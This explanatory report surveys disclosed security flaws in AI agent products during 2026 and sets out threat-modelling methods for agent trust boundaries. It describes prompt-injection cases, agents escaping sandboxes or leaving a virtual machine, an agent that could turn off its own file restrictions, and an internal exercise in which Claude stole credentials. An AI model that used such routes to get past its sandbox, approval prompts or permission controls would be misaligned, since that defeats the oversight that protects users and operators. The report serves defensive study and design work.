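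The security company LayerX found in April 2026 that Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. The extension checked which site a message came from but not who had put the script there. Another extension with no special permissions could therefore give Claude arbitrary instructions and reach the user's Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub account. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed and described it as a confused deputy problem.

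In May, Anthropic limited requests from the page to nine fixed tasks, so a script could no longer write its own instructions. But three of the tasks read the user's email, calendar or most recent Google document, and Manifold Security then found that a script could still start them. The extension responded to any click on a particular button without checking the browser's record of whether a person or a script had made it (The Hacker News, 2026).

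The May fix changed what a caller could request but did not establish who was calling. By default, Claude showed an approval box before reading anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. For users who had chosen to let Claude act without asking, the task ran without a prompt, and the rating rose to 9.6. In both cases, the attacker first needed a malicious extension in the victim's browser.

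Manifold proposed a one-line fix that rejects clicks made by scripts. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80 of the extension, confirmed that the check was missing and found no patch as of 14 July. Anthropic brought the extension out of beta in August, and GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) describes it as having built-in defences against prompt injection. Such defences deal with hostile text, so they would not by themselves stop a forged click that selects one of Anthropic's own prompts. Manifold reproduced the flaw with three Claude models, as expected for an error in the extension's code.

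Manifold also found that the extension's side panel read its permission mode from its own web address, so one value in the address could turn off all approval prompts. Only the extension could build such an address, so an attacker could not exploit this weakness by itself. But if a future flaw let an outsider set the address, the outsider could remove the approval step that protects most users. Manifold recommends that the panel always start in the mode that requires approval.

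The assumption failed more seriously in Claude Dispatch, which lets people send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, published by the company Forever Security in November 2026, Weizman showed that a browser extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on the agent's computer. An extension on someone's home computer could even reach a work laptop if both computers were signed in to the same Claude account.

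The approval prompt gave no protection because a malicious browser extension could also approve prompts in the user's place, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). The request and its approval came through the same browser, so whoever controlled the browser controlled both. A confirmation on the computer that runs the command would avoid this weakness.

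Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that the underlying design remains because other Claude features also let a web page direct an agent on a user's machine. Forever Security promotes control of extensions as part of the answer and has a clear commercial interest in doing so. Even so, an agent that accepts instructions from a browser is only as secure as that browser.

### Treating sandboxed files as harmless

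Coding agents often work in a sandbox that lets them write files only in one project folder. Developers have tended to assume that this protects the rest of the machine. But other programs also read the project folder, and they run without the sandbox's limits.

Pillar's researchers found and reproduced seven ways past the restrictions on agents in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen and colleagues write that in almost every case, the agent stayed inside the sandbox and wrote something that a trusted program outside later ran or treated as safe. For example, Cursor's agent could change a file that the editor's Python extension then ran while looking for installed versions of Python. The sandbox worked as designed, but the editor ran the file with the user's full permissions.

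Three other cases followed the same pattern with different files. Two involved project settings that determine which tasks Cursor or Antigravity runs, and one involved the folder where Git keeps its records. Programmers have long used such files to automate their work, and editors trust them on the assumption that a person wrote or reviewed them. That assumption is unreliable when an agent can write to the files.

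The remaining sandbox cases did not depend on project files. Docker is a background service that runs programs in isolated containers, and it often has wide access to the machine. Agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could send requests to Docker from inside their sandboxes, and Docker could then do things the agents were not allowed to do. Antigravity's sandbox permitted everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete. Cohen and colleagues recommend a sandbox that instead forbids everything except what its designers allow.

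Five of the seven cases have fixes, including the Codex filter flaw, and Cursor's developers released several of their fixes in version 3.0.0. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but considered the flaws difficult to exploit. Cohen and colleagues predict that thousands more such flaws will follow, but seven cases are too few to support that forecast. Pillar also sells a product that monitors what happens to agents' files after they leave the sandbox. The vendors' fixes are better evidence than the forecast that the problem is real.

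A vendor can close this gap by stopping the agent from writing files that other programs will run, or by applying the agent's restrictions to the programs that read them. Cohen and colleagues suggest both, and also suggest recording whether the user, the downloaded project or the agent created each file. The first measure is inconvenient when a programmer wants the agent to set up a build task, so they propose asking for approval in that case.

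### Leaving the restrictions within the agent's reach

In August 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running coding agents, which became very popular within weeks. Its sandbox limited where an agent could write files, and the agent needed approval to write elsewhere. The design assumed that the agent could not change these limits without approval.

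The harness also had a control interface, through which the user's browser could change an agent's permissions. OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533* explains that the sandbox left connections within the machine open, so the agent could reach this interface too. The interface required no password and accepted any request with a line naming a trusted address, even though the sender writes that line. An agent inside the sandbox could therefore give itself full access and turn off approval prompts.

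The developers had written the check to stop hostile websites from using the interface through a visitor's browser. It worked for that purpose because web browsers do not let a page falsify the line being checked, but other programs can write anything there. As with Hardy's compiler, code that had been safe became unsafe when its circumstances changed.

To rule out that the sandbox had been off, OX's researchers started two sessions with the same default settings on one machine and gave both the same command to write a file outside the project. The sandbox blocked the command in the first session. In the second, where the agent had already used the control interface, the command succeeded. The session log recorded the change of permissions as the user's because the harness could not distinguish between a request from the agent's shell and one made by a person.

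An attacker would still have needed to get the agent to read hostile text and the model to act on it. That is a weak safeguard, because the sandbox is meant for cases where the model has been misled. If the user had made the interface reachable over a network, an outsider could also have controlled the agent directly, without going through the model, and downloaded every stored conversation.

OX Security reported the flaw on 24 August, and DeepSeek released a fix three days later in version 0.1.2-alpha.1. OX tested that version and confirmed that the fix worked. On npm, a public library of software packages, the fixed releases start one version later, according to The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026).

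OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026) attributes the flaw to a server that checked the origin the sender claimed instead of the connection's real origin. That explains the attack from the network, but checking the real origin would not by itself stop the agent, because its requests come from the same machine as the server. To keep an agent from changing its own permissions, a harness has to block the agent's access to the control interface or require proof of identity that the agent cannot obtain.

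### Passing on an identifier as plain data

Developers can build agents with the Claude Agent SDK, a software kit from Anthropic. When a user returns to an earlier conversation, the application gives the kit a session identifier, which the kit passes to Claude's command-line program. The Python version of the kit relied on this identifier being only a label and did not check that it was.

Command-line programs accept both options and ordinary values, and tell them apart by their form. Security NEXT's *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that a value written like an option could therefore change the program's settings, for example by defining a new MCP server that might run any command as the program started. The SDK's permission rules would not apply, because they govern what the agent does later.

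The advisory (CVE-2026-96620) rates the flaw critical, but only applications that accept session identifiers from outsiders, for example through a web address or a form, are exposed. Those that create and store their own identifiers are safe. The rating reflects how bad a successful attack would be, so a team still has to find out where its identifiers come from.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.121 on 17 July 2026 and published the advisory on 16 October, so developers who update regularly were protected before they knew of the problem. The attack does not need a language model because the harm happens before the agent reads anything, so a review that covers only prompts would probably miss it.

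### Treating agents in a shared environment as separate

Dialogflow CX is a Google service for building customer-service chatbots. A company may have several agents in one project and give each employee permission to edit only some of them. This arrangement works only if editing one agent doesn't affect the others.

Developers can add short pieces of Python code to an agent. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) reports that all of a project's agents with such code ran it in one shared environment managed by Google. The code had permission to alter that environment, including the file that executed every agent's code. Someone allowed to edit one agent could therefore take over the others.

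Varonis showed in its own Google Cloud account that an attacker could read conversations and make a chatbot ask customers for their passwords. The attacker could then restore the original code, so the agent would look normal in Google's console while the altered environment stayed in use. The model was not at fault, and the permission system correctly established who could edit an agent, but the environment did not confine the edit to that agent.

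The shared environment could also contact the public internet, even if the customer had set up a security perimeter around its data, because Google ran the environment outside that perimeter. In addition, it gave the code access to credentials for one of Google's service accounts. That account had few privileges, so Varonis treats this as a design fault that would become dangerous if Google ever gave the account more privileges.

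Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and resolved the issue in June. Varonis knew of no attacks before the fix, and eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* reports that Google knew of no sign that customers had been compromised. This is weak reassurance, because the customer's logs did not record the change to the environment. Varonis suggests that customers check their records for unusual edits to agents, though an attacker may have removed the code afterwards.

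Agents can also have excessive permissions without a shared environment. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, studied agents deployed on Vertex AI, another Google service. The default permissions of one compromised agent gave access to data across the customer's project and to restricted source code in a Google-owned project. In both services, a list of who could edit each agent would not have shown what a single agent could access.

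### Assumptions, boundaries and repairs

Microsoft and Google could fix their flaws on their own servers. Most of the other fixes protect only people who install a new version. The fix for Claude for Chrome is the one Manifold proposed.

| Assumption | Boundary | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved content is only data | Retrieved content to model | EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft patched the service in May 2025 |
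| A filter reads a command as the shell does | Model output to tool | Mistral Vibe, Roo Code | Vibe 2.25.4; none for Roo Code, so users must switch |
| Settings in an opened project belong to the user | Project files to harness | Junie CLI, ZCode | Junie CLI 26.8.3; unclear for ZCode |
| A click comes from the user | Web page to browser extension | Claude for Chrome | Reject clicks made by scripts |
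| Files written inside a sandbox are harmless outside it | Sandbox to host | Cursor, Antigravity | Cursor's fixes, several in 3.0.0; no reported fix for Antigravity |
| An agent cannot switch off its own restrictions | Sandbox to the harness's control interface | DeepSeek Harness | Version 0.1.2-alpha.1 |
| An identifier passed to a program is plain data | Application to command-line program | Claude Agent SDK for Python | Version 0.2.121 |
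| Permission to edit one agent does not reach others | Agent to shared environment | Dialogflow CX | Google fixed the service between April and June 2026 |

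## Why are these flaws often recognised only after someone finds them?

Most of the assumptions behind these flaws look easy to question once someone has written them down, yet experienced developers shipped products that relied on them. This is in large part because of how companies and researchers divide the work of building and checking agents, and how quickly the products change. But the flaws may also have been harder to foresee than they now seem, because almost any failure looks more predictable in hindsight.

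### Sound parts in an unsound combination

Snyk Labs, the research group of a security company, showed how an attacker could exploit two MCP servers that each work correctly when an agent connects to both. One server fetches web pages, and the other converts files to a simple text format. Hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to read a private file through the second server and send its contents out through the first.

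*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that nobody is responsible for preventing the failure. One maintainer handles network access, another handles file conversion, and the host application's developer chooses the tools. None of them is responsible for enforcing the rule that text from a web page must not cause the agent to read and send a private file.

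Zheng and colleagues looked for such gaps systematically by turning the specifications of five agent protocols, including MCP, into formal models. A program called a model checker then searched each model for a sequence of up to 12 operations that would break a security rule. They also joined the protocols in eight pairings, as happens when one agent passes a tool's result to another, and checked 43 rules that should still hold across the join. The checker found a way to break 30 of them. One pairing joined MCP to a protocol with strong identity checks, but these didn't help much because knowing who sent a text doesn't make the text safe to act on. No protocol assigned responsibility for enforcing rules across the join.

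Zheng and colleagues chose the rules themselves, and a broken rule means that the specifications permit a bad outcome, which a careful developer might still prevent. The figure of 30 is therefore not a failure rate for products. The team tested only two of the eight pairings against real software. Their work provides good evidence that the specifications leave gaps, but little evidence of how often developers fill them.

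The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have tried to deal with the ownership problem through a Security Interest Group, which receives security topics and passes each one to the group that owns it. The Security Interest Group's description lists several topics that fall between two groups, including some kinds of confusion over access tokens.

Unclear ownership can't be the whole explanation, though, because a company can also miss a gap between parts it owns. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account that includes several "risks we missed", gives an example from Claude Cowork. This desktop agent runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside party reported that hidden instructions in a file could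 make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service.

The data left even though the sandbox worked. Anthropic had thought of the approved list as a set of safe destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function at that address. The repaired version allows a request only if it carries the session's own credential.

Security documents can leave the same kind of gap. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a connector to Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, and excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model. The exclusion is reasonable because HashiCorp can't repair someone else's model, and putting it in writing helps customers. But they still have to work out what a misled model could do with the connector. Benchmarks may not help them much because, as Jing and colleagues point out, many still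 test one boundary at a time, while real failures cross several.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A reviewer compares what a program does with what it should do. If nobody has recorded what one component expects from another, the reviewer can find only faults that look wrong on their own.

Claude Code, for example, asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts working there. The question is useful only if nothing in the folder can run before the user answers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that broke this rule. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings while starting up, and those settings could contain commands. The rule is easy to check once someone states it, but the code that loaded the settings and the code that asked the question could each have looked correct to a reviewer. Anthropic now delays reading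 a project's settings until the user has agreed.

MCP has the same problem on a larger scale. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls the protocol's original design "flexible and underspecified" and compares it to early web protocols. The specification makes authorisation optional and doesn't define how to link a session to an identity. Some drafts recommend that access tokens expire, but the core specification doesn't require it. Two developers can therefore follow the specification and still make incompatible assumptions about who has checked a request.

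Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 clauses in a mid-2025 version of the specification. Only 59 (21.5%) are unconditional requirements, while 78 are requirements that apply only in certain circumstances and 138 are recommendations or options. The designers had a reason for this, since an agent whose tools never change does not need rules about announcing changes. But it lets developers of the official software kits make different choices. Yang and colleagues found that when a server's tools change, the TypeScript kit notifies the agent and the Python kit does not.

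A missing optional feature isn't necessarily a security flaw. The notice about changed tools gives little protection against a hostile server, because the server's operator can leave it out. The counts show how much the specification leaves to developers, but not how many disclosed flaws resulted.

A written rule is also not enough if nobody enforces it. The MCP specification requires servers to sanitise tool output, but Zheng and colleagues found that the official software kit doesn't attempt this, and all five of their test injections passed through it unchanged. The rule may be impossible to satisfy fully, since developers have no reliable way to remove instructions from ordinary text. A reviewer who saw the rule might still have assumed that the kit sanitised the output.

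### Where researchers have looked

Research on agent security has concentrated on what goes into the model. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) measured this with a systematic review, which uses a fixed search and fixed rules for including papers. They searched six databases for work from January 2023 to December 2025, screened 743 records and kept 85. They sorted the vulnerabilities in each paper by the part of the agent where each one arises.

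| Layer | What it covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in prompts, documents and other input | 56 (66%) |
| Brain | Reasoning, planning and goals | 35 (41%) |
| Interaction | Exchanges with other agents, memory and surroundings | 24 (28%) |
| Action | Calling tools and running code | 4 (4.7%) |

Some papers count towards more than one layer. Forty-seven of the papers mainly presented attacks and 12 mainly presented defences, or 3.9 attack papers for each defence paper. The other 26 were surveys and frameworks.

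Hossain and colleagues think convenience explains much of the imbalance. Anyone who can send text to a model can study prompt injection, whereas studying sandbox escapes requires a working agent with realistic tools. Researchers also had datasets of hostile prompts before they had good test environments for agents. In addition, a new attack tends to get more recognition than a modest improvement to a defence.

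The exact percentages may be imprecise. One reviewer classified most of the papers, though a second person checked 15 of them and agreed on the type of vulnerability 94% of the time. The figure for the action layer looks low because the review's own table of vulnerability types cites nine works under that heading, though nine would still be few. The review's end date matters more, since many of the studies of MCP servers, advisories and sandboxes appeared in 2026 and may have narrowed the gap.

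Published papers are also only indirect evidence of what product teams examine, since a company may test its sandbox thoroughly and publish nothing. But teams borrow benchmarks and checklists from papers, so a shortage of research on tools and code execution probably affects what they look for. Most of OpenClaw's advisories, by contrast, concerned the harness rather than the text the model reads.

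Anthropic describes a more direct case of misplaced defences. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to steal credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user appears to want, and here the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped the theft.

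### Disagreement about what counts as a flaw

Even after someone finds a flaw, the vendor may not accept that it is one. Security teams usually want a reproducible attack, clear harm and an obvious fix. Zheng and colleagues point out that a failure spread across several components is hard to present this way because each step can look intended.

In February 2026, LayerX reported that a single calendar entry could let an attacker run code on a computer with Claude Desktop Extensions, MCP servers that users install in Anthropic's desktop application. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the extensions run outside any sandbox, and Claude can choose how to combine them. When the researchers made a vague request for Claude to handle their latest events, it treated instructions in an entry as part of the task and carried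 them out through another extension. LayerX rated the flaw's severity 10, the maximum score.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw because it "falls outside our current threat model". The company argued that the user must have installed the tools deliberately and allowed them to run without prompts, and should be as careful with them as with any other software. Roy Paz of LayerX objected that agents are useful only if people give them deep access, and that AI companies then disclaim responsibility for the consequences. He wants an explicit division of responsibility between vendors and users.

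Anthropic is right that the user's choices made the attack possible, but the danger came from combining two tools the user had approved. Someone who approves a calendar reader and a program that runs code has not obviously agreed to let anyone who sends them an invitation run code through those tools.

A larger dispute followed in April over how MCP starts servers on a user's machine. The official software kits do this by running a command taken from the application's configuration. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that this design leads developers to let outsiders influence the configuration, and so run commands of their choosing. OX, which sells protection against such mistakes, listed ten affected products and reported running commands on six live platforms. It asked Anthropic to restrict which commands the kits will run, a change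 that would affect every program built with them.

According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and left it to developers to check their input. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains the reasoning for a related case, in which the server or client is hostile. A local server can already run any code because someone chose to start it, so the connection between server and client "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to run such a server with fewer privileges has to isolate it themselves.

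Both positions have merit. The kits must run some command to start a program, and limiting them to a list of permitted commands might not work, since in one of OX's ten cases, attackers could get around such a list. But when so many products make the same mistake with the same kits, a safer default would probably prevent more harm than patching each product separately. Responsibility for that change has also been less clear since December 2025, when, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body.

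Sometimes the faulty code belongs to neither the vendor nor the user. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had watched Cowork's agent leave its virtual machine and read and write files across a Mac, far outside the folder they had connected. The vulnerability was in the operating-system kernel. Anthropic closed the researchers' report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. But Anthropic had chosen the virtual machine to keep the agent inside that folder, so its customers depended on the kernel even though Anthropic had not written it.

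If a vendor closes a report as intended behaviour, the flaw may never receive a CVE, and developers of similar products are less likely to learn from it. The MCP case also shows that one disputed design can be recorded as many separate faults in other people's products.

### Boundaries that move after the review

A review describes a system as it was at one moment. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that someone deploys without restrictions because it handles nothing sensitive. They later use it to process information about people or equipment at a location, so the original decision, though reasonable at the time, no longer applies.

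A connected tool can also change without any action by its user. Anthropic distinguishes between local tools, whose code users can inspect and keep at a fixed version, and remote tools, which their operators can change at any time after approval. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server presented a harmless description when the user installed it, then switched to a hostile one after its second use. Many agents don't ask for approval again when this happens. The Model Context Protocol project's security group has taken up the question of whether to treat such a change as a new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event.

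Automatic approval changes who decides whether an agent may act. Claude Code originally asked permission before writing files, running commands or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, which may only mean that most were harmless. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the requests accumulated, so it added a mode in which software approves the safer actions. That mode stops about 83% of the actions in which Claude goes further than it should. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often.

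A threat model based on a person reading each command becomes less accurate as users gain experience. For instance, the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome were more dangerous for users who had turned approvals off, although the faulty code was the same.

Developers also move boundaries to make a product more reliable. At first, all of Cowork's agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop that calls the model outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some needed to reach other programs on the computer. Anthropic judged that moving the loop had little effect on security, but a review of the original design could not have shown that.

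It is hard to tell how many disclosed flaws arose from changes like these, because an advisory usually lists the affected versions of a product but not when anyone last reviewed its design. The explanation is plausible and the changes are well documented, but there is usually no evidence linking a particular change to a particular flaw.

### Were the flaws really foreseeable?

Flaws often seem to be recognised late partly because the public record consists mostly of flaws that somebody missed. If a team notices a bad assumption during design and removes it, no advisory appears. The record would look much the same even if teams caught nine out of ten flaws before release.

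Hindsight bias is a second reason for doubt. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. He told some participants how the war had ended but gave different groups different endings. Those who read that the British had won put the probability of a British victory at more than half on average, compared with about a third among people given no ending. The other endings also seemed more likely to the people who believed they had happened.

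Participants who knew the outcome also gave more weight to the facts that pointed towards it. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated its probability. The effect is therefore hard to remove by deciding to ignore what one knows.

Someone who reads an advisory about an agent learns which assumption failed, but the design may have rested on hundreds of assumptions, most of them sound. Anthropic's account of the risks it missed has the same limitation, because its engineers wrote it after they knew what had gone wrong.

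Hindsight bias is a much weaker explanation for flaws that repeat old mistakes, as most flaws in the public records do. The NSA cites a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run code because the program accepted unverified input. It comments that "well-known security weaknesses can resurface" when developers of AI tools neglect basic security. Developers could have found that flaw without predicting a new kind of attack, so it was probably missed because nobody reviewed the program or the review was not thorough enough.

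A familiar type of weakness can still be hard to find in a new place. Programmers have long known not to pass a stranger's text to a command line, but to find this flaw in an agent they also had to realise that a stranger's email could reach the command line through a model. When a flaw depends on such a chain, reviewers may have missed something they should have caught, or the flaw may seem obvious only in hindsight. Published advisories seldom include enough detail to tell which.

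Dated records from before the disclosure would help show whether a flaw was foreseeable. If a company's threat model named the assumption behind the flaw and nobody acted on it, the team failed to follow up. If there was no threat model, the team missed a chance to find the flaw. If several careful reviewers examined the right part of the design and missed the problem, it was probably harder to foresee than it now appears. Comparable products can also help. One of the eleven agents in Adversa AI's test of command filters resisted the attack, so at least one team had found a workable design before the disclosure.

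An experiment could separate the two more directly. Researchers would give one group of reviewers the original design, without any hint of the flaw, and record everything they flagged. They would tell a second group about the flaw and ask how likely those reviewers would have been to find it. The difference between that estimate and the first group's success rate would measure the bias. Experiments have already shown that what code reviewers are told to look for affects what they find.

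Such an experiment would also have to count false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to everything would predict every flaw. Yang and colleagues' automated analysis found 1,270 places where official MCP software kits left out part of the specification. It marked 1,265 of them as potentially exploitable. The researchers submitted a random sample of 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20, so many of the warnings were probably valid. But marking nearly every item as potentially exploitable does little to help a team decide which to fix first.

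## How can a team map trust boundaries at the design stage?

Threat modelling lets a team write down what a design relies on before an attacker discovers it. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes it through four questions from the security author Adam Shostack: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job?

The best-known method, STRIDE, is much older than AI agents. Newer methods cover prompts, tools and memory, or focus on what a successful security check does not prove. All of them can help a team notice its assumptions. But in the most detailed study of STRIDE described below, student teams missed nearly two-thirds of the threats. There is also hardly any evidence about how many flaws such methods prevent in real agents.

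### Drawing the system

Teams usually start with a data flow diagram. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) describes the diagram's four kinds of element: external entities such as users, processes that do the work, data stores, and the data flows between them. The team then marks the trust boundaries.

For the purchasing manager's email agent, the external entities are the manager, the supplier and whoever drafted the contract. The mailbox, the contract archive and the agent's saved notes are data stores, and the harness, the model and each tool are processes. Drawing the harness and the model as one box labelled "agent" would hide the point where output leaves the model, which is where all 41 of Ma and colleagues' model-dependent flaws occurred.

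The diagram also has to match the deployment. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analysed Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. It found that the threats depend on which of five architectures a company builds. In one of them, the shopper's agent and the merchant's agent use the same MCP server, so a hostile server can influence both sides of a sale. The protocol leaves the choice of architecture to each company, so a diagram of the protocol alone would not show the shared server.

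*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, an online playbook, recommends that once the diagram exists, the team group components into zones of similar trust and list every point where data or control passes between zones. At each point, the team checks whether the receiving side verifies the caller's identity and permission, validates input, encodes output safely, encrypts the connection, limits the rate of requests and keeps a log. The team also records anything the system trusts without verification, and rates the boundary as strong, moderate or weak.

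The supplier's email could pass nearly all of these checks. The mail server can confirm the sender's domain, encrypt the connection and log the message, but the email can still contain instructions for the model. For an agent, the most valuable part of the exercise is therefore the list of things the system trusts without verification.

Assumptions also determine which threats a team considers. In Scandariato and colleagues' study, one student team assumed that its system had unlimited storage, which ruled out some threats to availability. Another assumed that other systems shared the storage, so it had to consider more ways for data to leak. Both teams documented their assumptions, as the exercise required. But *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) reports that threat modellers in practice often leave theirs implicit.

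### What STRIDE catches and misses

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is an acronym for six kinds of threat.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone impersonates a legitimate user or program | An outsider writes in the supplier's name |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or software without permission | Someone alters the agent's saved note about the supplier |
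| Repudiation | A user can deny having done something | The log doesn't show whether the manager approved an email |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information | An image address in a draft carries contract terms to an outside server |
| Denial of service | Someone makes a resource unavailable | A flood of messages keeps the agent from answering |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access they should not have | The supplier's text makes the agent use the manager's access to the archive |

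The categories that analysts check depend on the type of element. In the version that Scandariato and colleagues describe, external entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. Data stores and data flows are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes are open to all six categories. For each category that applies to an element, analysts work through a tree of typical threats, drop those that their assumptions rule out, and document the rest and possible ways to prevent them.

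Many of the agent flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026 fit these categories well. A script that clicks a button in Claude for Chrome is spoofing the user. In DeepSeek Harness, an agent could elevate its own privileges, and the log recorded the change as the user's, which is a repudiation problem.

Prompt injection fits the standard scheme less well, because the harm belongs under elevation of privilege, which the scheme applies only to processes. Suppose the supplier's email is genuine and unaltered but contains an instruction to the model. An analyst who checks that data flow for tampering, disclosure and denial of service may find nothing wrong. The analyst has to notice the problem later, at the model, and remember where the text came from.

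*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover data poisoning, attacks on machine learning, autonomous decisions and interactions between agents. This is partly unfair, since poisoning a data store is a form of tampering and an agent that impersonates another is spoofing. STRIDE's six categories are broad enough for most attacks on agents, but so general that an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection could go through all of them without thinking of it.

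STRIDE is also about adversaries, so it doesn't help with the agent that accidentally emails the wrong Mike. The team itself has to add such accidents to the threat model.

### Treating the prompt as a boundary

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, published in February 2026, adapts threat modelling to AI. For agents, it mainly advises treating the software that assembles the prompt as a "first-class security boundary". Assumptions about trust accumulate there as the software retrieves, transforms, stores and reuses text. Microsoft reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at the most obvious boundaries.

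A team can draw prompt assembly as a separate process with one arrow for each source of text, and label each arrow with who could have written or changed that text. For the email agent's saved notes, the label may include the supplier. Tracing what each source can influence later in the system is a separate task.

Microsoft recommends treating every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. It suggests separating system instructions from untrusted content, marking outside data, limiting which tools and addresses the agent can use, and requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions. Teams should also check the agent's output before data leaves the system. The limits on tools and addresses are probably the most dependable, since they work even if the markings have no effect on the model.

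Teams often rank threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft advises against this for very large systems, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends setting priority by impact and choosing the response by likelihood. Human review may be enough for rare, severe failures, but frequent ones need automatic controls. This reasoning is weaker for an agent with ten users. Microsoft also suggests listing the things the system must never do, which works for a system of any size. For the email agent, the list could include sending a contract to an address the manager has not confirmed.

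### Layers and lists made for agents

Huang's alternative to STRIDE is called MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. It divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each.

| Layer | What it contains | One of its threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying AI model | A hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour |
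| 2. Data operations | Databases and document retrieval | Someone plants hostile content in the documents |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | A library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers and cloud services | An attacker moves from one machine to others |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Someone feeds false data to the monitoring tools |
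| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply across the other layers | An attacker takes over an AI system used for security |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, business applications and other agents | A hostile agent impersonates a legitimate one |

A team assigns its components to the layers and looks for threats, first within each layer and then across layers. It then rates the threats, plans controls and keeps the threat model up to date. In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker breaks into a container in layer 4 and plants data in layer 2, which corrupts the next update of the model in layer 1.

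The layers help a team remember parts it might leave off a diagram, such as logs, but they are not trust boundaries. The playbook puts MCP servers in layer 3, which would include both servers in the Snyk Labs attack, one that fetches web pages and one that reads private files. A team that looked only for threats between layers could miss the attack. The playbook avoids this problem by devoting one of its ten phases to trust boundaries.

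It is also not always clear which layer a threat belongs to. Huang puts tool misuse under layer 7, but the playbook puts it under layer 3. Huang's lists of threats for the seven layers omit prompt injection, which appears only in a later example about conversational agents, while the playbook adds it to layer 1.

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is simpler to use because it is only a list of risk classes. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced it in December 2025. It is separate from OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications.

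| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hostile content changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent leaks or misuses credentials or access |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone compromises a component the agent loads |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code |
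| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted content affects the agent's later behaviour |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent conceals its actions or pursues its own course |

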